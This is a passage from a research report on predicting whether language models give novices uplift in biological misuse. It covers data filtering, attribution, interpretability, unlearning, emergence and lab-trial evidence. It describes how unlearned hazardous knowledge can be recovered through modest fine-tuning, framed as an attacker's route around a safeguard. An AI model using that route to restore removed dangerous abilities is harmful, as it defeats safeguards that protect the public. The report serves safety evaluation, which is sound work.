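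None of these experiments involved human users, so they measured the models' ability, not uplift. Maiwald and colleagues say that their tests do not measure the ability to cause harm. If filtering removed only facts that a novice could find online in an afternoon, the model's test scores would fall but its uplift over the internet would barely change. But a small drop in score could mean a large drop in uplift if the lost knowledge was what people could not get elsewhere.

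The method Roland and colleagues developed would allow a direct test. They gave an 800-million-parameter model a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training on text about a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes the core, so switching off a module removed most of the corresponding ability. With a more capable model built this way, a trial could randomly assign people to use it with the virology module on or off. Any difference in success between the two groups would be the uplift due to that module, which is much easier to interpret than a comparison between people with a model and people without one.

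### Tracing an ability to its sources

Filtering training data relies on a guess about which text gives a model a capability, and the guess can be wrong. When Chen and colleagues added a second classifier, which had done best on their labelled examples, the model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier picks out text about medicine, which is not necessarily the text that makes a model better at medicine.

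Training-data attribution tries to measure the contribution of each piece of text. The ideal way would be to retrain the model once without each document and see how its answers change, but no one can retrain a large model millions of times. Influence functions estimate the result instead. The researcher picks an answer of interest and works out which small changes to the parameters would make it more likely. For each training document, they then work out how giving it a little more weight in training would have changed the parameters. A document scores highly if the two changes point the same way. In symbols, the score of document d for answer a is

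g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

where g(d) and g(a) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the answer, meaning the rates at which each loss changes as each parameter changes. H is a matrix that describes how those rates themselves change. A positive score means that more weight on the document would have lowered the loss on the answer. For a large network H is far too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it, and they need to check the scores by retraining.

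*Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, includes such a check on biosecurity knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned a strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, mostly from the proxy biology documents. They then used an attribution method called MAGIC to score how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the proxy test. When they removed the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retrained, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

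The scores clearly identified text that mattered more than average. But the experiment traced what a model learned from a short fine-tuning run on mostly relevant text, which is much easier than tracing an ability through all of pretraining. We also can't tell from a 0.062 rise in loss how many more questions the model would get wrong, let alone how much less useful it would be to a novice.

Attribution could help most in predicting uplift by revealing whether a model has learned facts or procedures. If the model answers by recall, the most influential documents should contain the answer. If it has learned a procedure, they should show that procedure applied to other examples, and the same documents should influence its answers to many different questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied influence functions to this question and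 concluded that reasoning relies on learned procedures.

Later work has studied the question by choosing the training data instead of tracing it. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no facts about the world. Different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills in later training. So models can learn useful methods from material unrelated to the subject in which they later apply them, and a filter for dangerous subjects would not remove that material.

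O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific knowledge from a small subset of documents. This would explain why filtering training data works on such knowledge but does not reliably prevent broader tendencies, such as producing toxic language. The relevant text may still be scattered, however. For example, Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from short phrases inside English documents.

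Both kinds of learning could contribute to uplift. A model that recalls published facts mainly saves its user some searching. One that has learned how to diagnose a failed experiment could help with a problem nobody has written about, and it might keep that ability even if the hazardous papers were removed from its training data. Practical laboratory advice probably draws on both kinds of learning. The proxy test in *Bergson* can't distinguish them because it consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers.

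### Recall and reasoning inside the network

Interpretability research studies how a trained model answers a question, whereas attribution studies the data the model was trained on. Interpretability researchers record the network's activity, but a part of the network can respond to an idea without contributing to the answer, so they also disable or alter that part to see whether the answer changes.

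A common test case is a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin, or it could associate Dallas directly with Austin without representing Texas. If a researcher replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California and the answer changed to Sacramento, that would be good evidence for the two-step route. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 questions of this type through Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, and found groups of neurons associated with the idea of a capital and with places in Texas.

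*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) tested whether models use different parts of their networks to recall facts and to reason. The researchers gave language puzzles to models from the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, found the parts most active in factual recall and those most active in multi-step inference, and disabled each set in turn. Disabling the recall parts lowered factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact. Disabling the reasoning parts caused a similar drop in multi-step inference. The separation appears to be real but partial. The models kept most of their factual recall, so either the researchers had not found all the parts involved or other parts could take over.

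The brittle shortcuts that Lee and colleagues warn about appear to be common. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models frequently bypass multi-step reasoning, for example through neurons that link the start of a chain of facts directly to its end. Some models ignore the order of operations in arithmetic, which gives the right answer only for some problems. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) adds that even genuine multi-step recall doesn't follow a neat sequence. Recalling an early fact makes a model more likely to recall a later one, and vice versa. A researcher who expects the steps to happen in order could misread what the network is doing.

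A model that relies on shortcuts instead of combining facts may not be able to help when a novice's experiment goes wrong in a way that no textbook covers. In the Active Site trial, the models often gave wrong answers on the second core task. Outsiders cannot tell whether the models lacked the relevant facts or had them and failed to combine them, but a developer with access to the network might be able to. Training data or search could probably supply missing facts, while a failure to combine facts would probably require better reasoning, which developers are working on anyway.

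So far, though, the detailed results concern state capitals, puzzles and arithmetic. These questions have short answers that are easy to check, while useful laboratory advice can run to several pages and depend on hundreds of facts. Researchers could also mistake a model's recognition of a subject for competence in it. Rathi and Radford trained simple detectors on the internal activity of their filtered models, which scored around chance on medical exams. The detectors could still distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as before, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

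### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Typically, researchers train the model further to make it worse on the unwanted subject while keeping it as good as before on everything else. They then test it on the unwanted subject. In more careful studies, they give it a little more training and test it again, because a model may fail the first test without having lost the knowledge.

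Models often regain knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites seven earlier studies in which this happened after modest further training, and concludes that unlearning tends to suppress knowledge instead of removing it. However, a capable model might instead be quickly relearning the subject. Researchers can test this by giving the same training to a model that never knew the subject.

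O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models treated by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a network's internal activity on chosen subjects. After further training on general encyclopaedia text, the circuit-broken models regained much of their performance on the biology test, while the filtered models did not improve. If the circuit-broken models had learned the answers from that text, the filtered models would have learned them too, so the circuit-broken models must have retained the knowledge.

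Rathi and Radford found a similar difference in medicine. Their unlearned model initially predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, so an ordinary test would have ranked it last in medical knowledge. But at the largest model size, it needed only one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning data to recover as the model trained with medical tokens removed. A model that scores worse on a test of current ability can therefore be the more capable one after a little fine-tuning.

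Not every unlearning method fails in this way, so it would be wrong to assume that unlearned knowledge is always still in the model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method that left models answering only 3% of the forgotten questions correctly, even after further training. A stronger attempt to restore the knowledge raised accuracy to 15% on topics left out of the retraining. The test covered specific facts, and a method that erases those may not erase a broad skill such as troubleshooting, which has no single list of answers to forget.

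If a trial gave novices a model that had undergone unlearning and found no uplift, the result would show that those novices couldn't recover the knowledge through ordinary use. That may be enough if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers no way to retrain it, but it would not show what a more skilled person could get from a downloadable copy. Roland and colleagues test for recovery through retraining by fine-tuning every model on the same small sample of the unwanted subject before measuring what it knows. They say this represents an attacker with limited means, and that someone with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of the ability even from a filtered model.

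### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

The methods so far examine one model, or a matched pair, at a time. Forecasting also requires some idea of how an ability develops as models get larger and train for longer. A dangerous ability might be missing from one generation of models and fully formed in the next, leaving no time for a trial in between.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gave the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. It added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from small models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the sudden jumps in ability could be a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores such as exact-match accuracy can jump sharply while the underlying probabilities improve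 smoothly and predictably.

If a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it completes 11% of attempts, and at 95% it completes 60%. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would therefore see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though the model was improving steadily at the individual steps.

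The choice of metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on two broad multiple-choice exams. It used accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three began to improve noticeably only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two distinct groups, and a network's internal organisation can change during training.

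The tipping point in pretraining loss is useful even if nobody can explain it, because developers can predict loss much better than they can predict exam scores. They could use it to decide which models to test most closely. But researchers found the tipping point for particular exams after the fact, and there is no reason to expect the same value for laboratory troubleshooting.

For misuse, the all-or-nothing metric is often the right one. A person who gets nine steps out of ten right has still failed, so a jump in completed tasks matters even if it results from smooth progress on the individual steps. The mirage argument is a reason to measure the steps as well, because they give earlier warning. In the Active Site trial, participants with model access were ahead at most steps but not in finishing the core sequence. This is roughly what one would see if the models helped a little with each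 step but most people still failed somewhere. It is also what one would see if no advice could get people through one particular step, in which case further progress on the others would not help more people finish.

Uplift also depends on whether a model's help is better than what the user could get elsewhere. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that part of the debate has moved from whether a metric is continuous to how it compares with a task-relevant baseline. If a user can already find mediocre advice online, a model whose advice improves from useless to mediocre adds nothing, but further improvement of the same size starts to help. Smooth progress could therefore produce no uplift for several model generations and then a good deal of it.

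### Absent, unused or general

Predicting uplift requires knowing whether a dangerous ability is absent from a model, present but unused, or based on general reasoning that will improve as models grow. Each method is better at establishing some of these conditions than others.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | That an ability depends on particular text and is absent without it | Whether a much larger model would work out the missing parts |
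| Training-data attribution | Whether an ability draws on specific facts or on general methods | Whether the same holds for open-ended practical advice |
| Interpretability | Whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out | Whether it does the same on unfamiliar problems |
| Unlearning followed by retraining | That an ability was present but unused | Whether an ordinary user could ever reach it |
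| Training dynamics | Whether an ability has grown steadily with scale | What is driving the growth, and where it will stop |

What to expect from the next trial depends on which of these conditions holds. If the model lacks the ability, better prompting won't produce it, although new training data or documents supplied by the user might. If the model has the ability but doesn't use it, practice or fine-tuning could be enough to make a finding of no uplift outdated. If the ability depends on general reasoning, a forecaster should expect it to improve with each new generation of models, even when the developer has filtered dangerous text out of the training data.

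It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because one successful attempt to elicit the ability proves it is present, while a claim of absence rests on the failure of every attempt so far. O'Brien and colleagues note that their own attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined person could extract. Claims of absence are therefore most convincing when a developer can show both that the model was never trained on the relevant text and that it learns the subject as slowly as a model known to lack that knowledge.

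The evidence on general reasoning is the weakest, and it matters most for future models. In the experiments so far, filtering became more effective as models grew, which suggests that specialised abilities depend heavily on specialised data. But those models had at most a few billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful supplied in the prompt. They call for experiments to test this on models of more than seven billion parameters.

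## Why a capable model may not help its user

A model can have a dangerous ability without its users benefiting from it. The same gap appears in medicine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, then judged what was wrong and whether to see a GP, go to hospital or do something else. Language models do very well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on web searches or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know which details the model needed, and its replies frequently mixed good recommendations with poor ones. A lack of manual skill can't explain the result, because the trial required none.

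Something similar happens with troubleshooting questions in virology. On a test from the nonprofit SecureBio, experts averaged 22%, novices using models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices would have roughly doubled their score by copying the latest models' answers. They may have used older models, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough that they probably also failed to get good answers or didn't trust the ones they got.

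In the Active Site trial, participants had to do the physical work as well, and people who have studied the trial disagree about what held the participants back. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the models may have given them wrong advice, or they may not have known how to get good advice out of the models. All of these could be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. For example, better models would correct wrong advice but do much less to make up for a lack of tacit knowledge.

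### From a question to a working experiment

When a novice's cells keep dying, the model may not know the likely cause, which is a failure of ability. It may know the cause but not suggest it because the novice only asks "why didn't this work?" and leaves out the detail that matters, which is a failure of elicitation. If the model suggests several causes and the novice follows up the wrong one, that is a failure of recognition. A novice who gets the right advice and understands it may still spoil the next attempt, which is a failure of execution.

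A weakness at one step can be harmless if the next step is strong. An expert will often reject a wrong answer that a novice might act on. Some errors are also easier for a novice to spot than others. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reports that early in the Los Alamos pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and audio. It repeatedly told participants to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. This caused a lot of confusion, but participants could at least see that the button wasn't there.

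Choosing the wrong materials is a harder mistake to catch, because the wrong tube can look exactly like the right one. Joe Torres, who co-authored the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, and that nobody could acquire them by reading the entire internet. These skills include the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures depend on. A language model that learned mostly from text would have little of this to pass on. It also could not easily correct a novice's technique through a chat window, because the novice may not notice a mistake and so may never mention it.

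The trial's usage data offer some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, even though participants with access to models used them more often than any single internet resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching some skills, such as keeping work sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

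YouTube's popularity suggests that people without models already had a good way to learn the physical work, which left less for a model to add. It doesn't directly explain why the two groups did about equally well, because both had YouTube.

The results on individual tasks fit this explanation badly. Cell culture depends heavily on manual skill and visual judgement, so the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the models came closer to making a significant difference on it than on any other task. People with models also needed fewer attempts. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists help with tasks involving tacit knowledge among the signs of a modest benefit. Much of the difficulty of the second core task lies in planning, where a language model ought to be useful, but the models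 didn't help people finish it.

In October 2026 SecureBio published a more general criticism of the idea, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they observe that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment requires. They argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

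This is a judgement by experienced biologists and deserves some weight, but it isn't a measurement. It is also more relevant to risk than to uplift. If novices can learn the basic skills from videos, the barrier is low for everybody, and a model might add little to an existing danger. The laboratory trial is hard to reconcile with the view that inexperience hardly matters, because only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence in eight weeks. However, the path that Jia and colleagues have in mind may be easier than that sequence.

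### What participants actually used

Telling a model's bad advice from a participant's bad technique requires a record of what each participant did at each step. METR (2026) named one part of this, finding the models' errors in hundreds of pages of conversation, as an open problem for anyone running such trials. A team from SecureBio and RAND attempted it in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), reconstructing participants' timelines from the trial's records and analysing their conversations with the models.

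Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at one decision in the second core task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them. They could work out the answer at a computer, from information that everyone had. The researchers picked this decision because the rest of the task depended on it and because a model with enough context should have got it right. The researchers could also check the outcome fairly easily in participants' laboratory notebooks.

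The original analysis made this step look easy because it counted a request as correct even when only some of the options in it were correct. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues coded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench. Many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect options, so Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person according to what they had used in their final attempt.

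According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Under the original coding, the success rate at the bench would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%.

Wrong choices at the planning stage ruled out 31 people, and something later stopped another 17. The 41% is best read as an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general. In that case, the others would have done worse than 41% even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who planned wrongly would also have failed in the lab.

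By a rough calculation, correcting the planning errors could have doubled the success rate among people with models. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.75. Even on these generous assumptions, about two-thirds of the people with models would still have failed.

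The models may not have caused all 31 planning errors. The notebooks record what people used but not why, and a person could have chosen wrongly after ignoring good advice or asking a poor question. But the transcripts suggest that the models caused at least some of the errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also found that they often recommended the wrong materials for this task.

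The recoded figures also cover only the people with models. The internet group faced the same decision, and 14 of its 76 members completed the task. Under the original coding, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although people with models submitted their first requests sooner. Applying the stricter coding to the internet group would show whether the models made this decision worse or just failed to improve it. Either way, bad advice is a good explanation for the lack of uplift on this task, because a model that is often wrong about the central decision is little more useful than a search engine.

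Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that the older models were much less robust to poor prompts. They conclude that trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. That is a reasonable expectation for the planning decision, but less certain for the task as a whole. Better advice about materials would get more people to the bench work, but more than half of those who had planned correctly still failed at that stage. Newer models could also help prevent those later failures if bad advice caused some of them, but they would help less if the cause was poor technique.

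Rodriguez and colleagues' work isn't fully independent of the essay on tacit knowledge, since both come from SecureBio and Nelly Mak is an author of both. But it is much stronger evidence than the essay because it is based on what particular people did rather than on a general view of how hard laboratory work is.

### Did novices ask badly?

People with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used them at all, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. Around 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show details that a novice wouldn't think to describe.

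Participants may not have had enough training in using the model. The four-hour course had general exercises on prompting and on dealing with false answers, but no examples from the study's own tasks. The rules also barred participants from studying those tasks outside the sessions. A determined person working alone would face no such limit and could spend months learning what a model does well.

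Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with models became less likely to believe that the models were helping them, while people without them became more likely to believe that models would have helped. Neither group could see what help the other was getting. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to limitations of the models rather than the difficulty of the work. The change is consistent with models giving wrong advice, but also with users never learning to ask good questions.

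Participants who used the models more did not clearly do better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis, the odds ratio for success was 1.39 for heavier use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more use brings more success, and suggest that effective use may need more prompting skill than participants had.

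Comparing heavy users with light users gives much weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the models but each person decided how much to use them. Somebody whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help than somebody whose cells are thriving. Heavy users might therefore have been the ones having the most trouble, and the models could look useless even if every conversation had helped a little. The models could also look more helpful than they were if the most motivated people both asked more questions and practised more at the bench.

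The intervals are also wide, so the data can't distinguish a strong positive relationship (an odds ratio of 2.73) from a moderately harmful one (0.71). The amount of use is a poor measure of its quality, since a hundred vague questions may help less than one good one.

Experience with language models before the trial is a better variable to examine, because group assignment could not have changed it. Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of model access in cell culture depended on this experience and found no significant evidence that it did (P = 0.12). Such a test needs far more participants than a test of the main effect, so this is only weak evidence that practice wouldn't help. A stronger test would randomly assign some participants with model access to several weeks of prompting practice and give the rest only the four-hour course. METR considers it an open question how novices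 can learn to draw out the knowledge in new models.

### What newer models get right and wrong

Newer models can also fail to use what they know when no novice is involved. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent received the records that existed at the time and had to commit to the next step without seeing what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 40.8% of the scoring criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 40.5%.

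The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right one to do next. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. This is a failure of elicitation, and it suggests why experts and novices might get very different results from the same model, since an expert can often supply the hint and a novice may not know that one is needed. The scores are fairly rough because each agent made only one attempt at each task. The scoring criteria also follow what one laboratory did, so an agent might lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

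OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because everyday work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models are still not reliable laboratory assistants.

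Struggling novices have ambiguous data, such as unclear photographs. An image could make up for a badly worded question if the model can interpret it, but otherwise persuading the other 40% of users to upload images would achieve little. BioBasicsBench therefore tests an ability that matters for uplift, although without human users.

Progress also isn't uniform from one release to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capabilities.

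### What each explanation predicts

The explanations give different answers about who would benefit next. The table treats each as if it were the main barrier.

| Main barrier | Better models | Users with more prompting practice | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Little extra uplift, unless the model can watch the work and correct it | Little extra uplift | Can carry out good advice, but need no help with the manual work |
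| Wrong advice | More uplift wherever the advice improves | Some extra uplift, if users learn to check answers | Lose less to mistakes, because they notice more of them |
| Poor elicitation | More uplift, if the model copes with vague questions or asks for missing details | More uplift from the same model | More uplift than novices get from the same model |

The evidence that wrong advice caused failures is the strongest, at least on the second core task, where the notebooks record a specific mistake and how many people made it. Poor elicitation probably made things worse, since the older models did badly with poor prompts. The role of tacit knowledge is the hardest to assess because a lack of it tends to be blamed for any failures the other explanations don't cover. The 17 people who planned correctly and still failed may have lacked manual skill, but they may also have followed bad advice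 about the later steps.

How much a model helps experts depends largely on whether it can provide information they don't already have. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 produced new improvements to a common laboratory protocol and made it 79 times as efficient. This result is only loosely comparable with the Active Site trial, because participants there had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the study. It still suggests that a model of that generation could contribute much more in a setting better suited to using it, although making a protocol more efficient is a different problem from getting one to work for the first time. The result also doesn't measure expert uplift, which would require a comparison with experts working on the same problem without the model.

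Researchers could test whether wrong answers came from the models' limitations or the novices' questions without running another laboratory trial. They could have experts add the missing details to the novices' original questions, then give both versions to the models that the novices used. If the rewritten questions produced correct answers, the models had the ability and the novices had failed to elicit it. If the answers were still wrong, better prompting would not have helped. Giving both versions to a newer model would show how much it still depends on a well-written question. Testing whether a novice could carry out the corrected advice would still require a laboratory trial.

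## Whether knowledge of mechanism deserves weight beside a trial

The Active Site trial found no significant uplift, and the participants' notebooks later showed part of the reason. A sceptic could reply that the notebooks are irrelevant, because random assignment already shows whether the models helped, as precisely as a trial of 153 people can. Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone with a good medical trial also needs evidence of how the treatment works, and much of what they say applies to uplift.

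### The argument for using both

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what became known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. In the University of Kent's version, establishing that A causes B in medicine normally requires establishing that A and B are correlated, even after allowing for B's other known causes, and that some mechanism links A to B and can account for the difference A makes. The thesis is about how people find out what causes what, and leaves open what causation is.

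*Applying Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences* (Shan and Williamson, 2021) extends the thesis beyond medicine under the name "evidential pluralism". For uplift, the cause would be access to a model and the effect would be success at a task.

1. A correlation between A and B has many possible explanations, and only one of them is that A causes B.
2. If A does cause B, some mechanism leads from A to B, and it is strong enough to produce a correlation of the size observed.
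3. Anyone who claims that A causes B therefore needs good grounds for believing in both the correlation and the mechanism.
4. The direct way to test for the correlation is to measure A and B together. The direct way to test for the mechanism is to study the steps between them.
5. Reviewers should therefore consider both kinds of study where they exist.

Hardly anyone disputes that correlations can mislead. Shan and Williamson list a dozen explanations for a correlation other than causation, including chance, confounding (another factor affects both variables) and detection bias (researchers measure the outcome differently in the two groups). A good trial rules out many of these. In the Active Site trial, random assignment dealt with confounding, and mixing the two groups' samples dealt with detection bias. Chance remained a serious possibility because only nine people completed the core tasks.

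Requiring the mechanism to be strong enough rules out some lazy explanations. Shan and Williamson insist that a story about how A might cause B doesn't establish a mechanism, and that reviewers also need to consider anything that works in the opposite direction. A model might save a novice hours of reading and then recommend the wrong materials, so evidence that it saved time would not show that it helped overall.

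The argument's weakest step is from needing grounds for believing in a mechanism to needing separate studies of it. If a large trial finds a big effect and rules out the other explanations, a mechanism must exist, even if nobody has looked for it. Shan and Williamson accept this, and they also accept that knowledge of a mechanism can make a trial unnecessary. For example, we know enough about how parachutes work to be sure they prevent injuries, so we don't need a trial in which some people are randomly assigned to jump without one. The argument therefore shows that both kinds of study are relevant, and that studies of the mechanism matter most when the trials leave the question open, but not that every causal claim needs both.

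Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the original thesis ambiguous in several ways. "Mechanistic evidence" can mean a type of evidence, such as a laboratory study, or evidence from any source that a mechanism exists. The thesis may also leave unclear which mechanism the evidence should concern and how much evidence is enough. Illari supports two weaker versions of the thesis and rejects the stronger ones.

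All three distinctions matter for uplift. A strong version of the thesis might require a full account of how a model produces its advice and how novices use it, which nobody has for any frontier model. A much weaker version would require only good reason to think some route leads from the model's advice to the user's success. The evidence could come from inside the model, from chat logs or from the trial itself. It would need to cover both the internal mechanism and the user pathway, since a failure in either could prevent the effect.

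Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, observe that a proposed mechanism is only as well established as its weakest part. Proof that a model has mastered virology therefore can't establish uplift, because the user may still fail to elicit, recognize or apply what the model knows. But one missing part can prevent uplift, unless the user has a way around it. Good evidence that a model lacks an ability can therefore change an estimate of uplift more than equally good evidence that it has the ability, though the lack of an ability is much harder to prove.

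### Ranking the evidence instead

Evidence-based medicine began in the early 1990s partly as a reaction against treatment decisions that relied on eminent doctors' judgement. Those doctors often reasoned from theories about how the body works, and some of the resulting treatments were useless or harmful. Advocates of evidence-based medicine therefore ranked types of evidence by how prone they thought each was to bias. Systematic reviews and randomised trials usually come near the top of these rankings, and reasoning from mechanism comes near the bottom. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine still ranked it last in 2021, according to *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* (Williamson, 2021).

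SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes a similar ranking of evidence on biological risk from AI. Theoretical arguments rank lowest, followed by evals (tests of what a model can do, without human participants), then uplift trials in real laboratories. Attacks or near misses involving AI rank highest, though SecureBio notes that even then it could be hard to prove that the attacker would have failed without AI. SecureBio compares evals to test-tube studies in drug development, which fall between reasoning about a mechanism and testing a drug on patients.

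SecureBio ranks uplift trials above evals mainly because they measure what matters, whether real people succeed. It also warns that people could take a null result to mean there is no risk, when it means that the trial's design can't detect the risk. The Active Site trial might mislead someone worried about moderate uplift in this way.

It isn't obvious where experiments on a model's training would go in this ranking. SecureBio's lowest tier consists of evidence such as expert interviews, accounts of past weapons programmes and analogies with coding. Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data is different because it is a controlled experiment. Jones and colleagues similarly call it a category error to give mechanistic studies a single place in medicine's hierarchy of evidence, since such studies can be randomised trials, surveys, animal experiments or computer models, each with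 different weaknesses.

A training experiment can also strengthen an eval. SecureBio argues that evals are useful for ruling out a risk if testers try hard enough to draw out the ability. Testers can rarely be sure they have, so a poor score is more convincing when a training experiment also suggests that the model lacks the ability.

Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the Active Site trial, takes a middle position. He writes that trials may be "first among equals", but policymakers should look at all the available evidence. A trial covers only one threat model and may underestimate what an AI model can do in practice if other people take months to build useful tools around it. Four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running.

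An uplift trial does not always cost more than developing a benchmark, which weakens the cost argument for relying on other evidence. SecureBio puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large enough uplift trial. But Righetti reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and that two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can, however, run an existing benchmark on each new model for much less than it cost to create, whereas a new trial needs new participants and several more weeks in a laboratory.

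### Two models with the same trial result

Suppose researchers test two models, A and B, in separate trials of the same design. In each trial, 10 of the 50 people with the model succeed, compared with 5 of the 50 without it. Model A's developer trained it on everything available. Model B's developer filtered out text on the relevant subject, and later found that B learned the subject as slowly as a model that had never encountered it. Should we draw the same conclusions about both models?

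We should be more confident that A helped at all than that B did. Five extra successes could be luck, and luck is a more plausible explanation when the model seems to lack the necessary knowledge. Suppose an assessor considers only whether each model doubles the success rate or has no effect. Before the trials, the assessor thought these equally likely for A but gave doubling only a 5% chance for B. If people without a model succeed exactly 10% of the time, ten successes out of 50 are about nine times as probable with a doubled rate as with no effect. The assessor should now be about 90% confident that A helped, but only about 33% confident that B did.

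Larger trials would mostly remove this disagreement. If both trials were ten times as big and produced the same success rates, the assessor should be almost certain that both models helped. The assessor would then be wrong to insist that B's filtered training data kept it from helping. Either the filter missed something important or B helped in another way, perhaps by finding documents online and explaining them.

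Other differences between A and B would remain however large the trials were. Someone who prompted more skilfully than the participants might get much more out of A but little more out of B, so the two models might need different safeguards.

A large trial would be enough to estimate how many people like the participants would succeed with the same model in the same laboratory, and the training data would hardly matter. Much of the disagreement between evidential pluralists and defenders of evidence hierarchies comes from asking different questions. Hierarchies work best for judging what happened in a trial, but decisions about misuse nearly always involve people or models that weren't in one.

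### The heart drugs that increased deaths

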